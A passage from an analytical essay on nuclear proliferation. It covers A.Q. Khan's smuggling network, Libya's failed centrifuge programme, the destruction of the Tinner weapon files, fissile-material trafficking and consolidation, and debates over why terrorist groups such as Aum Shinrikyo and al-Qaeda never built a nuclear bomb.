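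It is hard to say how much Khan's help mattered to either country. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have mastered centrifuges without it. Salisbury points to research suggesting that a determined state could develop centrifuges anyway, and notes that both countries also bought a great deal themselves. Khan probably saved them time, but nobody can say how many years.

### The BBC China

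On 4 October 2003 a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, left the Suez Canal for Tripoli with containers it had loaded in Dubai. An American satellite was following the ship, and Italian authorities diverted it to Taranto at the request of the United States. Officials there gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, which consisted of thousands of centrifuge parts.

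Intelligence agencies, rather than export licensing or safeguards, had found the cargo, though they had been slow to act on what they knew. Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but governments did little, and American intelligence penetrated the network only around 2000. Urs Tinner later said that he had secretly helped the CIA, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*. The agency has not commented on his claim.

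The United States and Britain kept the seizure quiet for weeks. It gave them physical proof they could show Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, without revealing their informants. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Gaddafi was already negotiating with the two governments, so the seizure may have hastened his decision more than caused it. Libya then told inspectors what it had bought and from whom. Iran had admitted in October that it had foreign suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* (2004) concludes that Khan's clients, not his government, brought him down. Khan had reportedly written to his Iranian contacts urging them to tell the IAEA that the Pakistanis they had dealt with were dead.

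Even then investigators had missed a large part of the business. Malaysian police detained Tahir in November 2003, and he told them a great deal but did not mention South Africa. Police did not raid Meyer's factory until September 2004. They found 200 tonnes of equipment for Libya's plant, packed in 11 freight containers. The equipment had been there for more than a year while Meyer waited for shipping instructions.

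### What Pakistan's government knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan admitted the sales on Pakistani television and said that no government official had authorised them. General Pervez Musharraf, the president and army chief, pardoned him the next day. Pakistan put Khan under house arrest and allowed the IAEA to send him written questions but not to interview him. In 2008 Khan withdrew the confession. *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* (Crail, 2008) reports that Khan said the government had coerced him and that he blamed Western suppliers for the sales.

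Some evidence supports the official account. Pakistan began looking into the allegations in 2000, when its intelligence service searched a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea and found nothing. Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister from 1988 to 1990, said she had made it policy in December 1988 not to export nuclear technology.

But Bhutto also said that military officials and scientists had come to her several times with proposals to do just that, and that no Pakistani believed Khan had acted alone. Khan claimed that several army chiefs, including Musharraf, had known. Another of those chiefs, General Mirza Aslam Beg, denied knowing of any aid to Iran. All of these witnesses had a stake in the matter. Khan had reason to spread the blame, and Bhutto was a political opponent of Musharraf.

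The circumstantial evidence is stronger than the testimony. The army is widely believed to have controlled the nuclear programme, and Pakistan's export rules exempted agencies under the defence ministry. It is hard to see how Khan could have shipped used centrifuges out of a guarded state programme without any officer noticing. Pakistan was also acquiring missiles from North Korea when the centrifuge deliveries probably took place, though Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles in cash.

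The Pakistani government's involvement may have differed from one customer to another. An exchange of centrifuges for missiles would have benefited the state, so officials would have had reason to approve it. Libya paid cash, and most of its order came from private workshops outside Pakistan, so Khan had less need of his government's help. This is an inference from the kind of goods involved, and no published document settles the matter.

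Even if Khan acted without permission, he was selling the results of Pakistan's state nuclear programme. A criminal gang without a national nuclear laboratory behind it would have had little to sell. Pakistan also sheltered Khan when other governments wanted to question him. Salisbury calls the network a hybrid of state and non-state proliferators.

### Libya's unfinished plant

Libya tried to build nuclear weapons for about 20 years before giving up. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the agency's summary of its investigation, records a long series of unsuccessful purchases. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. In 1986 it bought a plant to process the concentrate, but assembled only part of it and never ran it. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians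 on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced one that worked.

Khan offered to sell Libya enrichment technology in January 1984. The official who met him thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great for the country, and Libya turned the offer down. In hindsight, he judged the difficulty better than his successors did. Talks resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received drawings and some components. Its leaders thought this was too little for what they had paid. The UN embargo of 1992 left much of the remaining equipment in storage in Dubai.

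Libya returned to Khan in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older Pakistani type and parts for another 200. By its own account, it first successfully tested a centrifuge in October 2000. It then began installing them in cascades, linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium step by step. None of the cascades was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

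Libya had meanwhile placed a much bigger order, for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type with everything needed to run them. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. Each machine had about a hundred different components, so Khan's associates had to obtain around a million parts. They spread production across workshops on several continents. The IAEA lists suppliers and intermediaries in 13 countries.

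The network delivered only some of what it had promised. Large quantities of parts began reaching Libya in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble a complete centrifuge of the new type from them. The South African workshop that was supposed to make the rotors could not do so. An earlier report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), adds that Libya had arranged to buy 20 tonnes of uranium in the form that centrifuges use but received only about two.

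Intelligence and press reports usually put the price at $100 million, though Libya may have paid or promised more. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, recalled that when his agency mentioned this figure to the Libyans, they said they had thought the price was $200 million. Either sum is small compared with even the lowest estimate for Iraq. Iraq also had to pay a large staff, while Libya was paying mainly for equipment.

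Libya therefore failed for two separate reasons, which accounts of the case often conflate. Khan's network could not make the most difficult parts, including the rotors, and Libya could not use the equipment it already had. The order for 10,000 machines is weak evidence of Libya's own abilities, since no team could have run centrifuges without rotors. The older machines are better evidence, because Libya had complete ones from 1997 and had still not finished a small cascade five years later. By comparison, Khan's own laboratory in Pakistan had enriched uranium within two years of its founding.

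Braut-Hegghammer blames the failure of Libya's nuclear programme on how Gaddafi ruled. He dismantled the country's institutions in pursuit of a "stateless state", which she argues damaged the programme even more than Saddam's division of the Iraqi government damaged Iraq's. The IAEA's findings fit this explanation. Libya repeatedly changed which government bodies ran the programme, and told inspectors that this was why so many records were missing. According to VCDNP's summary of her Vienna talk, Libya did not even come close to building a bomb.

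Albright and Hinderstein were less reassured, and thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, because Khan's associates had promised continuing technical help. Libya had also ordered a workshop where it could have made its own parts. The forecast depends on the sellers solving the rotor problem and staying on to train the staff. The sellers had a poor record, and some of their second-hand machines were so bad that Khan had to send replacements.

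Iran bought from the same people as Libya. It started with designs and a modest number of used machines and developed better ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, Iran and North Korea had technical expertise and a manufacturing base that Libya lacked. The comparison is uneven because they also had more time, since neither gave up its programme in 2003 as Libya did. But it does suggest that a buyer gains more from a few samples and engineers who can copy them than from a large stock of parts, because engineers who have built a centrifuge can usually work out why it has broken.

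The Arms Control Association argued in 2004 that a seller who could supply everything had undone the premise of supplier controls, which is that slowing the leakage of technology gives governments time to persuade a state to stop. In Libya's case, governments still had enough time. Libya had received six years of deliveries from a seller with an unusually wide range of goods, but it had no working plant when Gaddafi changed his mind.

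### The files on the Tinners' computers

Khan also sold documents, and in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya received papers on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had never assessed whether the papers were credible. Inspectors visited laboratories and military workshops and found no sign of work on a weapon. They concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make a weapon's components.

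Other weapon designs existed as computer files. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that Swiss investigators found them among more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data they had seized from the Tinners in 2004. Albright's institute said that investigators had also found a design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. That claim rests on the institute's report, but the IAEA independently confirmed that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the files, and he did not see how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them.

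The Swiss government found it difficult to destroy even the copies in its own offices. In November 2007 the cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything that investigators had seized from the Tinner family, and the IAEA oversaw the work. The cabinet said it wanted to keep the plans from terrorists. A diplomat who knew the case told Crail that he suspected another motive, to hide the Tinners' dealings with Western intelligence.

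*Fall Tinner* (2009), a Swiss parliamentary committee's report, found the decision disproportionate. The cabinet faced no specific threat when it acted, and it had waited 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the weapon plans before considering what danger they posed. It also never discussed a US suggestion to give the plans to a nuclear-weapon state that would let Swiss prosecutors consult them.

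The destruction was not complete either. In December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 folders of copied documents in his office's archive, some of them about building nuclear weapons. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) reports that the federal police had offered in 2006 to make the prosecutors a spare set of the evidence. Clerks put the folders in the archive for lack of space, and everyone forgot them. Other copies had reached two courts during appeals and also escaped the order.

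The Tinners accepted a plea bargain in September 2012, and none of them had to return to prison. Officials then destroyed the remaining copies in the presence of IAEA representatives, except for a few papers on enrichment that the agency asked to keep. The Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police's *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) put the number of pages about making nuclear weapons at 58. Carrying out the original destruction order took more than five years inside one well-organised country, and nobody can carry out such an order against copies whose holders are unknown.

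Weapon design files are easy to copy, but they don't supply fissile material or the means to make it. Libya held its weapon documents for about two years and was no closer to a bomb, because designs were not what it lacked. Leaked designs could still be dangerous, since a holder who already had the material and a capable team might get much more from them. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but someone who copies them has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

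### Why the known customers were all governments

All of Khan's confirmed or strongly suspected customers were governments, as were nearly all the others to whom he is thought to have made offers. In late 1990 he offered to help Iraq, whose officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that they had received nothing. Egypt apparently declined an offer, and Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's offer to Syria led to no assistance. Khan also visited Afghanistan sometime between 1997 and 2003, when al-Qaeda had its base there. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that members of the network helped al-Qaeda obtain nuclear secrets, but give no evidence of a sale. The Pakistani scientists known to have met al-Qaeda's leaders are a separate case.

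Price and the need for a site plausibly explain why no non-state group bought an enrichment plant. Few clandestine groups could raise $100 million, and Libya did not get a working plant for that sum. Libya also had somewhere to store its parts and somewhere to move them when it became worried about security, which a group in hiding could hardly have matched. Neither price nor the need for a site explains why no group is known to have bought documents, which must have cost far less and would have fitted in a suitcase or on a disk.

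For documents, the sellers' own interests may matter more. Khan reportedly told investigators that he had wanted to support other Muslim countries and to draw attention away from Pakistan's programme. Selling to al-Qaeda would have done little to support those countries and could have drawn attention back to Pakistan. It would also have put him at much greater risk. The United States had tolerated a good deal from Pakistan, but it would have been much less forgiving of a nuclear sale to terrorists, especially after September 2001. Khan could expect his government to protect him after sales to Libya, but he could not have counted on that after a sale to al-Qaeda. This explanation is inferred from his circumstances, since no published record shows him turning a group away.

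Chance may also help explain why Khan's three customers were all governments, because three are too few to establish a rule. North Korea is the only later seller that Salisbury compares with Khan, and its known reactor customer was also a government. North Korea supplied Syria with a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it was finished.

The record is also biased toward states, because much of what is known about Khan's sales comes from Libya and Iran, which had agreements with the IAEA and eventually had to answer its questions. An armed group would have faced no inspectors and had no reason to confess. The lack of any trace is good evidence that no group bought an enrichment plant, since a group could hardly have hidden one for 20 years, but it is much weaker evidence that no group ever received a copy of the files.

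## The view that fissile material kept the bomb from non-state groups

Libya's weapon documents were of little use to it without fissile material. A non-state group with the same documents would face the same problem, and many specialists think the lack of fissile material largely explains why no terrorist group has built a bomb. On this view, a group cannot make the material and governments guard nearly all that exists, so the group's other strengths and weaknesses hardly matter. Bunn and Wier (2006) set out the argument in detail in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had made a similar case for general readers in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, arguing that governments could prevent a terrorist nuclear attack by locking up every stock of the material.

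### The argument and what it rests on

Bunn and Wier find it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could produce highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium on its own. They cite the US Department of Defense, which said that producing the material accounted for 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon and more than 90 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first bombs. A group would therefore have to get material that a state had already made. Bunn and Wier doubt that a state would hand any over deliberately, which leaves stealing it or buying it from thieves.

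Bunn and Wier also argue that a capable, well-organised group with enough material might be able to make one crude bomb. Sceptics reply that Iraq had vast resources and still failed, so a small group could hardly do better. Bunn and Wier answer that Iraq spent its billions on producing the material, which a group that stole it would not have to do. A state also wants safe, reliable weapons that a missile or aircraft can carry, while terrorists could settle for much less. Bunn and Wier still rank a nuclear attack among the hardest that a group could attempt.

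The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon needs fissile material. | Physics |
| No plausible group could make the material. | The cost and failures of state programmes, and expert judgement about groups |
| No group has got enough of it from a state's stock. | Seizure records and intelligence, both incomplete |
| A capable group with enough material might build a crude bomb. | Expert judgement, partly from classified studies |

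This view assumes that a capable group could build a bomb if it had the material. If no group could, a shortage of material would be only one barrier among several, and removing it might change nothing. But this assumption has the least public evidence behind it. According to *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016), classified studies by several governments, including those of the United States, Russia, Britain and Australia, found it plausible, but outsiders cannot check those studies. The report also quotes a 2011 joint assessment by American and Russian experts, but Bunn was one of its authors, so it is not an independent opinion.

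The official judgements also do not fit easily with what is known about actual groups. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, American intelligence considered a crude bomb "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities if it could get the fissile material. But five years later, Bunn and Wier acknowledged that the sketchy information about al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not show that either had put together the capabilities it needed.

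The Manhattan Project figure is often cited, but it shows only that producing fissile material was the more expensive part of the work for the first state to attempt it. The remaining tenth of the budget still paid for a laboratory staffed by some of the best physicists alive, so the figure does not show that a non-state group could manage the cheaper part.

Iraq's crash programme of 1990 started from reactor fuel that was already highly enriched, so it came closer to testing that second part than the sceptics' comparison implies. War interrupted the work after five months, so we can't conclude that Iraq would have failed, but even a state with the material already in the country did not build a bomb quickly.

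### What thieves and smugglers have had

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. It contained 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency considers 359 (about 8 per cent) to be confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. It does not know the intent behind another 24 per cent.

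Only about 14 per cent of these incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes natural uranium. Most of the missing items are radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which can injure people but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

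The cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium are far fewer. Bunn and colleagues cite the IAEA's count of 16 cases of illegal possession, sale or movement between 1993 and 2014, 13 with highly enriched uranium and three with plutonium. A later IAEA fact sheet (2019) lists 14 trafficking cases up to 2018, four more in which the intent is unclear, and 19 unconnected with trafficking. The first figure is lower than the earlier 16 because the agency regrouped its records by intent, not because anyone disproved earlier cases, and the agency warns against comparing the new figures with the old. It is particularly concerned about highly enriched uranium that keeps turning up in scrap metal. Bunn and Roth (2017) report about 20 seizures of stolen weapons-usable material in a quarter of a century.

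Most of the seizures involved grams. A few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994, but according to Bunn and colleagues none was large enough for a nuclear detonation. In the largest attempt they mention, which never became a smuggling case, thieves tried to take 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1998. That would have been at most three-quarters of a significant quantity, and less if the enrichment was low, but they think it may have been nearly enough for a bomb.

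A 2011 case in Moldova worried Bunn and colleagues more than other recent ones, although the police seized much less than the sellers said they had. The smugglers claimed to have nine kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at most about a third of a significant quantity, and access to plutonium. They appeared to be better organised than most such sellers, and a real buyer from Sudan was trying to buy the material. Moldovan police believed that the ringleader, a retired Russian colonel, was still at large when Bunn and colleagues wrote. The uranium closely resembled material seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. Bunn and colleagues infer that smugglers have held a stolen stock of unknown size since the 1990s.

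Seizure records cover only smuggling that failed. Reporting to the IAEA is voluntary, and the agency does not know how many sales succeeded. Estimating undetected thefts from seizures would require knowing what share of thieves the police catch. The small quantities seized are not fully reassuring either, since some sellers offered the material as a sample of a larger stock, but sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Most trafficking looks amateurish to the IAEA, and some cases it classes as trafficking are frauds in which nobody had nuclear material to sell.

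The more fissile material has been stolen undetected, the less a shortage of it can explain why no group has built a bomb. Yet supporters of this explanation also warn that thieves may have taken much more than anyone has recovered. If a large stock has been on the black market for 30 years and no group has used it, groups probably lack something else as well, perhaps a reliable way to find the seller, the skills to use the material, or the wish to try.

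The two claims can both be true if the market works badly. A thief with a few hundred grams does not know whom to approach. A serious buyer cannot distinguish him from a fraud or a police agent, and would need many separate purchases to get a useful amount. This explanation fits the amateurish cases better than the one in Moldova, where a seller had found a buyer. Bunn and Roth report no evidence that a terrorist group has ever held a nuclear weapon or the material for one. As far as public evidence shows, scarcity has kept the bomb from these groups, but this may be partly because buyers and sellers were bad at finding each other.

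### Fewer places to steal from

Bunn and Wier estimated that the world's stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium exceeded 2,300 tons, enough for over 200,000 bombs. Hundreds of buildings in more than 40 countries held this material, under security that ranged "from excellent to appalling". Some of it was at universities and research institutes, because many research reactors used highly enriched fuel. Bunn and Wier cite US Department of Energy data on 128 research reactors or associated facilities that each held at least 20 kg.

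Governments have since removed the material from many of these sites, a process specialists call consolidation. Usually a reactor closes or switches to low-enriched fuel, and the highly enriched fuel goes to a country that already has a large stock and can guard it. Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), said that 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1992 and 35 at the beginning of 2010, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. NTI counted 25 in 2014. Its current nuclear security index lists 22 countries with a kilogram or more, though the earlier counts may have used a different threshold. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that 25 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium over the past two decades, which cleared dozens of facilities.

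Venezuela is a recent example. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (May 2026) reported that an American team, working with Venezuelan staff and the IAEA, had removed about 13.5 kg of uranium from a reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s. That is at most slightly more than half a significant quantity, but Venezuela had to guard it for three decades after the reactor stopped.

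Consolidation has reduced the number of sites thieves could target much more than the amount of material in the world. The NNSA, the US agency that ran the operation in Venezuela, says that it and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996, which is about a third of one per cent of the stock that Bunn and Wier described. The effort largely excludes military stocks, which Exchange Monitor put at 83 per cent of the total. The number of sites may still matter more than the tonnage in preventing theft, since one badly guarded laboratory could be more useful to a thief than a well-guarded military store with a thousand times as much material.

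The trend could also reverse. Hiroshima for Peace describes a planned American reactor experiment that, to save money, would use more than 600 kg of weapon-grade uranium, over 20 significant quantities. In July 2026 the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* described the fate of Iran's highly enriched uranium as still uncertain, amid an unstable ceasefire and murky negotiations.

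These removals make a future theft less likely, but they don't explain why no group built a bomb in the first years after the Cold War. Far more countries held the material in 1992 than do now, and security in the former Soviet Union was at its worst. If access to poorly guarded material were all that a group needed, one should have succeeded in those years. Either groups happened not to meet a thief who could supply them, or few were trying seriously at the time.

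### Enrichment in a small plant

The claim that no group could make its own material depends partly on the idea that enrichment requires an enormous industrial effort. That was true of the Manhattan Project, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that it stopped being true for states long ago. He argues that nearly every state could now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He also argues that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect.

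Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that engineering and manufacturing tools that were state of the art in the 1950s had since become ordinary, and that the technical barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". His team interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He thinks existing controls would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he studied, and he wants governments to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

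If that is right for states, something else must explain why no non-state group is known to have run an enrichment plant. Kemp's evidence concerns governments and the organisations they set up, so it does not show that a non-state group could do the same. He says that knowing how to run a research and development programme is still hard, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back.

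Libya is the more useful comparison for a non-state group, because it had money, secure buildings and complete centrifuges, and still had not finished a small cascade after five years. A group would have to recruit specialists in secret and keep them through long periods without results. It would also need at least hundreds of centrifuges and the uranium to feed them.

Whether a group could find a safe site is harder to assess. Kemp's point about detection concerns foreign intelligence, which looks for a plant inside a country whose government is hiding it. A plant that foreign intelligence cannot find does not need an army to protect it. A group, however, usually has to hide from the government of the country it is in, whose police can search buildings, question suppliers and arrest staff. A government that builds a secret plant controls its own police, and few groups have that protection.

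The jihadist group Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and held territory for a time. Bunn and colleagues judged that it had more money, land and people than al-Qaeda had ever had, and that it could manage large, long-term projects, but they found no public evidence of a significant nuclear weapons effort. Its territory was already shrinking when they wrote in 2016, so it may never have had the years of undisturbed work that an enrichment programme needs. But it seems never to have started a weapons programme, rather than to have tried and failed.

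No non-state group is known to have attempted an enrichment plant, so it is difficult to say which obstacle mattered most. The difficulty of enrichment may have deterred groups, or they may have preferred to look for stolen material, or had no interest in the bomb at all. Libya's experience gives some support to the first explanation. Its trouble with a small number of complete centrifuges suggests that skilled staff and years of practice are harder to obtain than a building. However, it is no longer convincing to say that groups were kept out simply because an enrichment plant has to be enormous.

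### Whether controls still buy time and detection

One could accept most of Kemp's engineering argument and still dispute his conclusion about states. Controls can be worthwhile even if they never make enrichment impossible, because delay gives governments time to persuade, threaten or wait, as it did with Libya. Kemp accepts that technology barriers can worsen a state's internal weaknesses. Poor parts may permanently prevent success in a badly run programme that might otherwise have succeeded eventually.

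But time helps only if somebody uses it, and the United States did not use much of it in Pakistan's case once it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The dispute over detection is sharper. A state that buys equipment abroad leaves traces. Foreign purchases exposed Iraq's centrifuge work to scrutiny and led investigators to Libya's. Kemp would answer that a state that makes its own centrifuges doesn't need to place those orders. If stricter controls push a state to do everything at home, they may remove evidence that intelligence agencies rely on.

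The record gives some support to each side. Several of the countries that Kemp credits with developing centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Pakistan, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Iraq, the states whose enrichment work caused most alarm, all sought foreign designs, machines or parts. So the states most able to do without imports were often not the ones that worried other governments, and controls could still delay or expose the states that did worry them. But these five may have bought abroad only because it was quicker, and a future programme might avoid the risk by doing without imports.

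The spread of enrichment matters for non-state groups even if none ever builds a centrifuge, because each new state that enriches uranium to high levels has a stock to guard, perhaps with little experience of doing so. Kemp expects most states to stop at the ability to make a bomb, as most have so far. But any that go further would add to the places a group might steal from, and a few could undo part of what two decades of removing such stocks have achieved.

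## The view that weak organisation and low demand kept groups from the bomb

Badly guarded fissile material was probably easiest to steal in the early 1990s, yet no group is known to have built a bomb with it. In explaining this, sceptics about nuclear terrorism put less weight on how well governments guarded the material. They argue that few groups wanted a nuclear weapon, and that any group that did would have had to run a long, secret project in which almost anything could go wrong. The American political scientist John Mueller made this case in *Atomic Obsession* (2009). Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) took the danger more seriously but also emphasised how many ways a plot could fail.

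### What a plot would involve

Mueller agrees with Bunn and Wier that a group could not make fissile material and that no state is likely to hand it any. In a later essay for the Cato Institute, he says the group would still have to bribe insiders to steal the material and trust brokers not to cheat or betray it. It would then need a workshop and a team of scientists, technicians and managers, who would have to disappear from their ordinary lives for months without making their families or the police suspicious. Finally, it would have to get the bomb into the target country, and the bomb would have to work the first time.

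Anyone who joins such a plot could sell the plotters worthless goods, demand more money or go to the police. Insiders would have good reason to change their minds, because the terrorists would want to cover their trail, starting by getting rid of their accomplices, as Mueller quotes Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, as saying.

In the Wilson Center's summary, Levi argues that a nuclear plot must succeed at every stage, so defenders need to stop it only once. Governments can therefore combine individually weak defences into a strong one. According to a review for the Arms Control Association, he calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism". *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, in Times Higher Education, reports his complaint that worst-case analysis makes the terrorist "ten feet tall". He instead describes one who is about five feet tall, short of resources and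 afraid of failure.

A leader who expects a nuclear plot to fail will probably spend the money on guns and ordinary explosives instead. If so, demand is low and few groups have tried partly because a bomb is hard to build, and more could try if it became easier.

### How few groups have wanted one

Even writers who worry about nuclear terrorism usually name very few groups that might attempt it. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay by James Moore, discusses a book by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues that sorts groups into apocalyptic cults, movements that mix religion with politics, nationalists, and single-issue campaigners. The book finds that most terrorists prefer methods they know, and that al-Qaeda was probably the only network with the characteristics needed to pursue a nuclear weapon.

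The other book, Graham Allison's *Nuclear Terrorism*, has a longer list that includes Chechen separatists, Jemaah Islamiyah in South-East Asia and Hezbollah. Moore calls it absurd to suggest that Hezbollah, which had seats in Lebanon's parliament and cabinet, was just waiting for its chance to attack the United States with a nuclear weapon.

*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) argues that motives change. In 1975 Jenkins thought terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead, but by 2006 he had concluded that many wanted both. An intelligence official also admitted that nobody had been tracking Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. So a short list of known suspects is good evidence that demand has been low, but a poor guide to which group might try next.

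### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more of what a nuclear project needs than any other non-state group known to have looked into one. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a catastrophic war was coming. The cult recruited science and engineering graduates in Japan and gained thousands of followers in Russia. Allison says the cult had a billion dollars in the bank, although others often give that figure for everything it owned, including land. Even a tenth of that would have covered the $100 million that Libya reportedly agreed to pay Khan.

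The cult tried to buy what it needed in Russia. Its members went there repeatedly in the early 1990s, and one senior member, Kiyohide Hayakawa, wrote a question in his notes about the price of a nuclear warhead. The cult is not known to have obtained a warhead or any fissile material. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau conclude in their RAND study, *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, that Russian officials seem to have been less corrupt, and Russian nuclear material more secure, than many Western analysts had claimed. That finding supports the view that a shortage of material stopped Aum.

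In 1993 Aum also bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, partly because it was interested in uranium there. Ore would not have brought the cult close to a bomb without an enrichment plant, which it never had. Aum sold the station the following year.

By then the cult was concentrating on chemical weapons, which it could make in its own buildings. Mueller cites an estimate by the analyst Anne Stenersen that the cult spent $30 million producing the nerve agent sarin. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about 20 people in all. Police raided its premises two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara in May. The raids ended Aum's weapons work, but its nuclear effort had stalled well before then.

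Aum's sarin programme poses a problem for Mueller's argument, because the cult did much of what he thinks a secret group could hardly manage. It recruited specialists, built a plant and carried on the work in a well-policed democracy. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation, which gave the cult time. But sarin is far easier to make than fissile material, and the attacks killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped. Aum's record shows that a group can keep a weapons project going in secret for a year or two if the police hold back, but it is weaker evidence that such a group could do the more difficult work of building a nuclear weapon.

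### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders talked about nuclear weapons more than they are known to have worked on them. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, concluded that al-Qaeda had been trying to acquire or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years.

Mueller objects that the only substantial evidence the Commission gave for this was an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993, in which swindlers deceived bin Laden's aides. The story apparently came from a man who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda, defected in 1996 and tried to sell his information around the Middle East. The journalist Lawrence Wright later reported that the supposed buyer and a Sudanese intelligence agent both said the episode never happened. Both may have had reasons to deny it, so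 the affair remains uncertain. If the story is true, al-Qaeda paid attention to the market but could not tell real goods from fake ones. Daly and colleagues found that even sophisticated terrorists looking for nuclear material had fallen for scams.

According to one of the wilder reports, bin Laden paid Chechens $30 million and two tons of opium for 20 nuclear warheads. Nobody found any trace of such weapons after al-Qaeda fled its Afghan bases in late 2001.

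A meeting in Afghanistan in August 2001 is better documented. Bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, discussed nuclear weapons with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. Mueller dismisses the talks as "academic" and says that neither scientist knew how to build a bomb. Allison worries more about their contacts, because the two men had founded a charity whose board included a scientist who knew about weapons construction, three generals, and the owner of Pakistan's largest foundry. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two scientists might still have introduced al-Qaeda to people who could build a bomb. But the United States invaded Afghanistan in October, which left al-Qaeda little time to follow up the meeting.

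Al-Qaeda's spending suggests that weapons of mass destruction were not a priority. Stenersen found that a recovered al-Qaeda computer showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on them, apparently for crude chemical and perhaps some biological work. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of what Aum invested in sarin. The computer may not have held the whole budget, but other sources also indicate that bin Laden refused to fund followers who wanted such weapons.

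After the invasion, experts from the CIA and the US Department of Energy examined what al-Qaeda had left behind. They found no credible information that it had obtained a nuclear weapon or fissile material, but they did find a document that discussed openly available ideas about the nuclear fuel cycle and some weapons-related issues. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 2001 attacks, reportedly said that the group's nuclear work had never gone beyond searching the internet. This is weak evidence, because the CIA had tortured him and he had reason to play down what he knew.

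David Albright took al-Qaeda's nuclear ambitions more seriously than Mueller did. He thought the invasion of Afghanistan had "nipped in the bud" whatever nuclear effort there was, and that al-Qaeda's chance of setting off a nuclear explosive was low afterwards. He put most weight on the loss of a safe base, whereas Mueller thought there was little to interrupt. Al-Qaeda's five years under the Taliban before 2001 somewhat favour Mueller's view, because the group had space and a tolerant host and apparently used them mainly to train fighters and plan conventional attacks. Daly and colleagues conclude that even large resources and a state's protection do not guarantee that a group will succeed.

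### Twenty steps and their arithmetic

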